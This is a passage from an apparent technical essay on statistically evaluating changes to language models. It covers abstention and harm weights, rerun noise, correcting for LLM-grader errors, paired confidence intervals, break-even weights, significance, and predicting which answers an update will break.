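At L = 1 the models look equally good, but only model A becomes more careful when L rises. The evaluator should also score each set of answers at the other weight. Model A's answers for L = 9 would score 0.27 at L = 1, and its answers for L = 1 would score −1.30 at L = 9. Model A therefore does better at each weight when it is told that weight than when it is told the other, which wouldn't happen if it simply abstained more whenever a prompt mentioned abstaining.

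Suppose the two models behave identically when the prompt states no weight. Training that turned model B into model A would then look useless on a closed test, although it would be valuable to a clinic that states L = 9 in its system prompt. The training would make no difference for a chatbot whose users never mention the stakes.

Whichever test the evaluator chooses, the runs before and after the intervention must use the same rubric. Otherwise the transition table mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of the prompt. For Grok 4 at L = 1, the prompt's effect was as large as that of the consistency check. If the intervention is stating the weight, the evaluator should add a third run that permits abstaining but gives no weight. In Moon's experiment, telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced more abstentions (55%)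 than giving it the full scoring rule.

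## Telling real changes from chance

Even when both runs use the same rubric, their results can differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention. The model may answer the same question differently from run to run, the grader may misjudge answers, and a different sample of questions might have changed the result.

### Running the unchanged model again

A robot experiment shows how much of an apparent improvement can be luck. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that briefly takes control when a robot arm seems to be failing. On a task that involved hitting a block with a hammer, the researchers repeated failed attempts with and without the program. With it, 63.5% succeeded, but 43.2% succeeded without it. The program also seemed to spoil 29.1% of the attempts that had originally succeeded, but 36.8% of those failed when repeated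 without it.

The program raised the success rate on this task by 13.5 percentage points, so it helps. Random changes cancel on average, so neither that net figure nor net benefit with fixed outcome values needs correcting. Repair rates, harm rates and the individual cells of a transition table do need correcting, so an evaluator should run the unchanged model twice and publish the changes between those runs beside the changes seen with the intervention. Here are the changes from the running example, with an invented rerun.

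| Move | With the intervention | Unchanged model, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong to correct | 30 | 8 |
| Correct to abstention | 90 | 4 |
| Wrong to abstention | 120 | 4 |
| Abstention to correct | 5 | 4 |
| Abstention to wrong | 5 | 4 |

The intervention turns 10 correct answers into wrong ones, but 8 would have changed anyway, so there is little evidence that it makes correct answers wrong. It clearly causes abstentions, though. An evaluator who applies an extra penalty for lost correct answers should apply it to 88 of them (the 100 lost with the intervention minus the 12 lost in the rerun without it).

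Runs with and without the program should take place close together in time. Sheng and colleagues repeated the same 324 trials in eleven rounds with identical code, and the success rate without the program ranged over 14.5 points. If the trials were independent, they would have expected chance to produce a range of about 9 points, and they don't know what caused the rest.

One rerun shows roughly how many answers change by chance, but not which ones. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested an older and a newer version of two small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Cacioli then applied the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than a test's measurement error. The index divides the change in a question's success rate by the standard error of that change, and the change counts as real if the result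 is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but by this index performance improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. Asking each question once, with the randomness turned off, showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those had not changed reliably by the index. It also showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably.

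The index probably counts too many changes as real. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions, most of which Llama 3 always got right or always got wrong. This made the standard error so small that a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a real change. Even without an update, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would differ by at least two between two sets of ten runs about half the time. Cacioli considers the method conservative because using separate standard errors for different levels of difficulty gave even more changes, but the method still has this problem for questions near 50%. An evaluator who needs to know whether a particular answer changed should use a standard error for that question, and probably more than ten runs.

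### When the grader is wrong

Evaluators usually have a language model grade the answers, and its mistakes can look like effects of the intervention. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked such a grader by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted. Across four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, the first round of checks produced 606 refutations.

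| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| False | 284 |
| Consistent with the guidelines | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

A study that relied on the grader would have reported about twice as many errors caught as there really were. After the rewriting, 76 refuted claims remained in the final answers, and 27 had been correct all along. The other 49 were real errors, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced. Sometimes the grader refuted a correct claim, and GPT-5.4 then replaced it with a false one.

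Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system cut errors by roughly a factor of ten, leaving real errors in only 1.7% of the final answers. This is too optimistic, because it counts only errors in claims that the grader still refuted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the grader's verdicts found that 5 were wrong. Given how the researchers chose the sample, this suggests that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or roughly 450 of 14,274. The margin of error is wide, from 95 to 963, but even the low end is well above the 49 they counted.

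A stronger model graded a sample of the same claims and agreed with the first grader 74% of the time. Its objections were useful for deciding which claims a person should check. Among the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 that the stronger model disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

For a grader that only decides whether an answer is correct, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the effect of its errors as a formula:

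measured share correct = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ is the share of other answers that it rejects. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, the running example's fall in accuracy from 60% to 53.5% would look like a fall from 61% to 55.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula for θ, using a sample of answers that people have labeled to estimate q₁ and q₀:

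θ = (measured share + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With three outcomes, the evaluator needs to know how often the grader mistakes each outcome for each of the others.

If this kind of grader is equally accurate before and after the intervention, its errors make a real change look smaller but don't create a false one. An intervention that changes how the model words its answers, such as how much it hedges, is a bigger problem because the grader may then make different mistakes. Under the grading prompt reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a false statement is wrong even if it comes with "I think". But terms vary, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions a model doesn't attempt.

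Suppose an intervention only adds "I think" to 100 answers, and 64 of them are wrong, the same share as among hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence*. If the grader mistakenly counts these answers as abstentions, the model appears to lose 36 correct answers and 64 wrong ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, its net benefit seems to rise by 0.028 at L = 1 and by 0.156 at L = 3, although the model gives the same answers as before. Some of that gain may be real if readers trust hedged answers less, but the evaluator would have to measure that effect separately.

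Graders can also miss real abstentions. When Moon stated the scoring rule in the prompt, models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of their replies. In another 7.7%, they gave no answer but didn't say so at the start. A grader that looks only for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence would count this second group as attempts. For one model at L = 3, switching between the two ways of counting abstentions changed net benefit by 0.273, about four fifths of what the intervention in the running example gains at the same harm weight (0.340). Moon recommends repeating important comparisons with a second method of counting abstentions that has also been checked against people's labels.

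In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, any answer that the grader failed to grade counted as not attempted, so a fault in the grading software could make a model look more cautious. It is safer to put such answers in a separate category and grade them again.

### A margin of error for net benefit

Even with perfect grading, the running example has only 1,000 questions. To estimate how much the result might vary with other questions from the same source, the evaluator gives each question a score, which is the value of its outcome after the intervention minus the value before. At L = 1, the scores are:

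| Score | Moves | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Wrong to correct | 30 |
| +1 | Wrong to abstention, abstention to correct | 125 |
| 0 | No change | 740 |
| −1 | Correct to abstention, abstention to wrong | 95 |
| −2 | Correct to wrong | 10 |

The mean is 0.070, the gain in net benefit calculated earlier. The average squared score is 0.380, so:

variance = 0.380 − 0.070² = 0.375

standard error = √(0.375/1,000) = 0.019

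95% interval = 0.070 ± 1.96 × 0.019, or about 0.03 to 0.11

This calculation is precise because it compares the same questions before and after. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons and gives the reason as a formula:

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 × Cov(after, before)

The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together. A question that was easy before the intervention is usually easy afterwards, so the covariance is large and the variance of the difference is small. In the example, the variance of the difference is 0.563 + 0.810 − 2 × 0.499 = 0.375. With separate sets of questions, the covariance would be zero, the standard error would be 0.037, and the interval would run from just below zero to 0.14. The evaluator would then need almost four times as many questions to match the precision of the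 paired test.

When two interventions have the same gain, the one that changes more answers has a wider interval. The pure filter and the clumsy retraining from earlier sections both gain 0.070, but the filter's interval is 0.04 to 0.10 and the retraining's is 0.02 to 0.12.

Wang divides the variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers. Averaging several runs reduces only the prediction noise. When Wang compared many pairs of models, prediction noise was usually the larger part, so averaging helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models typically has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging.

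The rerun shows whether averaging several runs is worthwhile. In the invented rerun above, the scores have a variance of 0.080, all of it prediction noise. If the model varies as much after the intervention as before, prediction noise accounts for about a fifth of the 0.375 variance. Averaging, however many runs are used, would then reduce the standard error from 0.019 to 0.017 at best, so the money would be better spent on more questions.

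Kalai and colleagues reduced noise in another way when they tested the consistency check. The check already generates two answers to each question, so they used the average score of those two answers as the baseline. Suppose one answer is right, the other is wrong, and the check abstains. At L = 1, the two answers' scores average zero and abstaining also scores zero, so the question adds nothing to the difference. If they had used only the first answer as the baseline, the same question would have counted for or against the check depending on which answer came first. The average doesn't bias the comparison, because both answers come from the same model and prompt.

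The significance test was a paired permutation test with 200,000 permutations. It randomly swaps the labels "with check" and "without check" within each question and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Yang and Wu's 200 diagnostic situations came from 50 cases, and Masimov and colleagues' 606 refutations came from 160 distinct claims. Treating related items as independent usually makes the interval too narrow. Sheng and colleagues used a bootstrap that kept all repeats of a trial together, and an evaluator can do the same with questions from the same case.

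### Unstable break-even weights

A bootstrap also gives an interval for the break-even harm weight. For each of a few thousand resamples of the 1,000 questions, the evaluator divides the fall in correct answers by the fall in wrong ones, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The evaluator can get a similar interval without resampling by using a formula to find every harm weight at which the interval for net benefit includes zero. In the running example, where the break-even weight is 0.48, those weights run from 0.29 to 0.72. Someone with a harm weight of 1 can therefore be fairly confident that the intervention helps.

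The ratio becomes unstable when an intervention produces only a small net reduction in wrong answers. Suppose retraining removes 25 wrong answers but adds 20 new ones, and loses 30 correct answers but gains 20. The break-even weight is 10/5 = 2. In about a quarter of the bootstrap samples, the number of wrong answers would stay the same or rise. The ratio's denominator is then zero or negative, so the ratio can't serve as a break-even weight. In samples where the number falls by only one, the ratio can be 10 or more. The interval for net benefit includes zero at every harm weight here, so we can't tell from this test whether anyone should use the retrained model.

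Yang and Wu's richer set of actions seemed to break even at a harm weight of 13.5, but that figure is very uncertain. The change lost a net 27 correct diagnoses, which is unlikely to be chance. But wrong diagnoses fell by only 2, with 14 removed and 12 added, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 8 to a fall of about 12, even if the 200 situations are treated as independent. With a fall of 12, the break-even weight would be about 2.3. With no fall, no harm weight would justify the change. An evaluator should report the intervals for both correct and wrong answers, and can add the share of bootstrap samples in which the intervention helps at each harm weight.

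### Does the gain have to be significant?

Some statisticians who work on decision curves think significance tests should not be used to choose between options. A scientist can wait for more data before accepting a hypothesis, but a hospital has to use one system or the other in the meantime, and keeping the old one is also a choice. If net benefit already includes everything that matters, the hospital should choose the option with the higher estimate, however small the difference. Uncertainty then matters for deciding whether to collect more data.

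Requiring significance can also make the evidence impossible to obtain. At L = 0.6, the intervention in the running example gains 0.016, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.05. If that estimate is right, a test would need about 7,400 questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and about 270,000 at L = 0.5, which is close to the break-even weight. Until someone ran that test, users would have to keep using the option that is probably worse.

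The value of more data depends on how much the system will be used. At L = 0.6, the intervention has roughly an 85% chance of helping, if nothing else is known about it. If it is adopted now, the chance that it does harm carries an average loss equivalent to about 1.2 correct answers per 1,000 questions. For a service that answers a million questions a month, removing the uncertainty would be worth up to 1,200 correct answers a month, which could easily justify a larger test. For a small office with 1,000 questions a year, it would be worth only about one correct answer a year, too little to justify the test.

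Caution is most justified when people already rely on the old system. Changing it disrupts their routines, takes engineering work, and may cause problems that the test didn't measure. A test of 1,000 questions can easily miss an error that occurs once in 2,000, and that error could matter more than any the test found.

Developers also try many interventions and keep the one with the best result, which makes that intervention look better than it is. If a developer tested 20 useless interventions with independent errors and a standard error of 0.019, the best of them would show a gain of about 0.036 on average. A second test seems worthwhile because the gain may shrink. In Sheng and colleagues' study, the gain across four robot tasks was 6.9 points in an early round, but 3.9 points when they repeated the test on new trials with the same settings.

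When neither of two candidates is in use yet, the evaluator should choose the one with the higher estimated net benefit, provided that the estimates are unbiased. If an intervention would change a deployed system, the evaluator should first subtract the cost of switching and the extra penalty for lost answers from its estimated gain. If the intervention was chosen as the best of many, the evaluator should measure its gain on a new set of questions. Requiring statistical significance after these adjustments would count the same reasons for caution twice. A published study should still report the interval around its estimate, since its readers have different harm weights and switching costs.

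### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could predict which questions a model would start getting wrong after an update, they could send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six sets of multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. Some signs came from a single model, such as its confidence. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much lower a probability the old model assigned to the new model's answer.

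No single warning sign worked best on every task. On multiple-choice questions, the best one was the new model's low confidence. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the old and new models often added useful information, but not for every update. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one alone. The old model's low confidence predicted the spoiled questions fairly well on multiple-choice questions but often little better than chance on programming, so they weren't simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

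Even the best results are less useful in practice than they look. On one large multiple-choice set, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on only the questions that the old model had answered correctly, but in real use nobody knows which questions those are. Across all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some broken answers but gives up some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three examples they describe in detail had a clear net gain. It gained 1.8 points on HumanEval (3 of 164 problems), and they chose the warning sign after seeing the results.

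They ran each model once with the randomness turned off, so anyone can reproduce their list of broken answers. But Cacioli's repeated runs suggest that a single answer can flip when the model's chance of being right has barely changed, and no warning sign is likely to predict such flips well. Whole subjects may be easier to check. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 got better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law. A law firm considering an update could therefore learn more from testing it on a few hundred legal questions than from trying to predict which individual answers will break.
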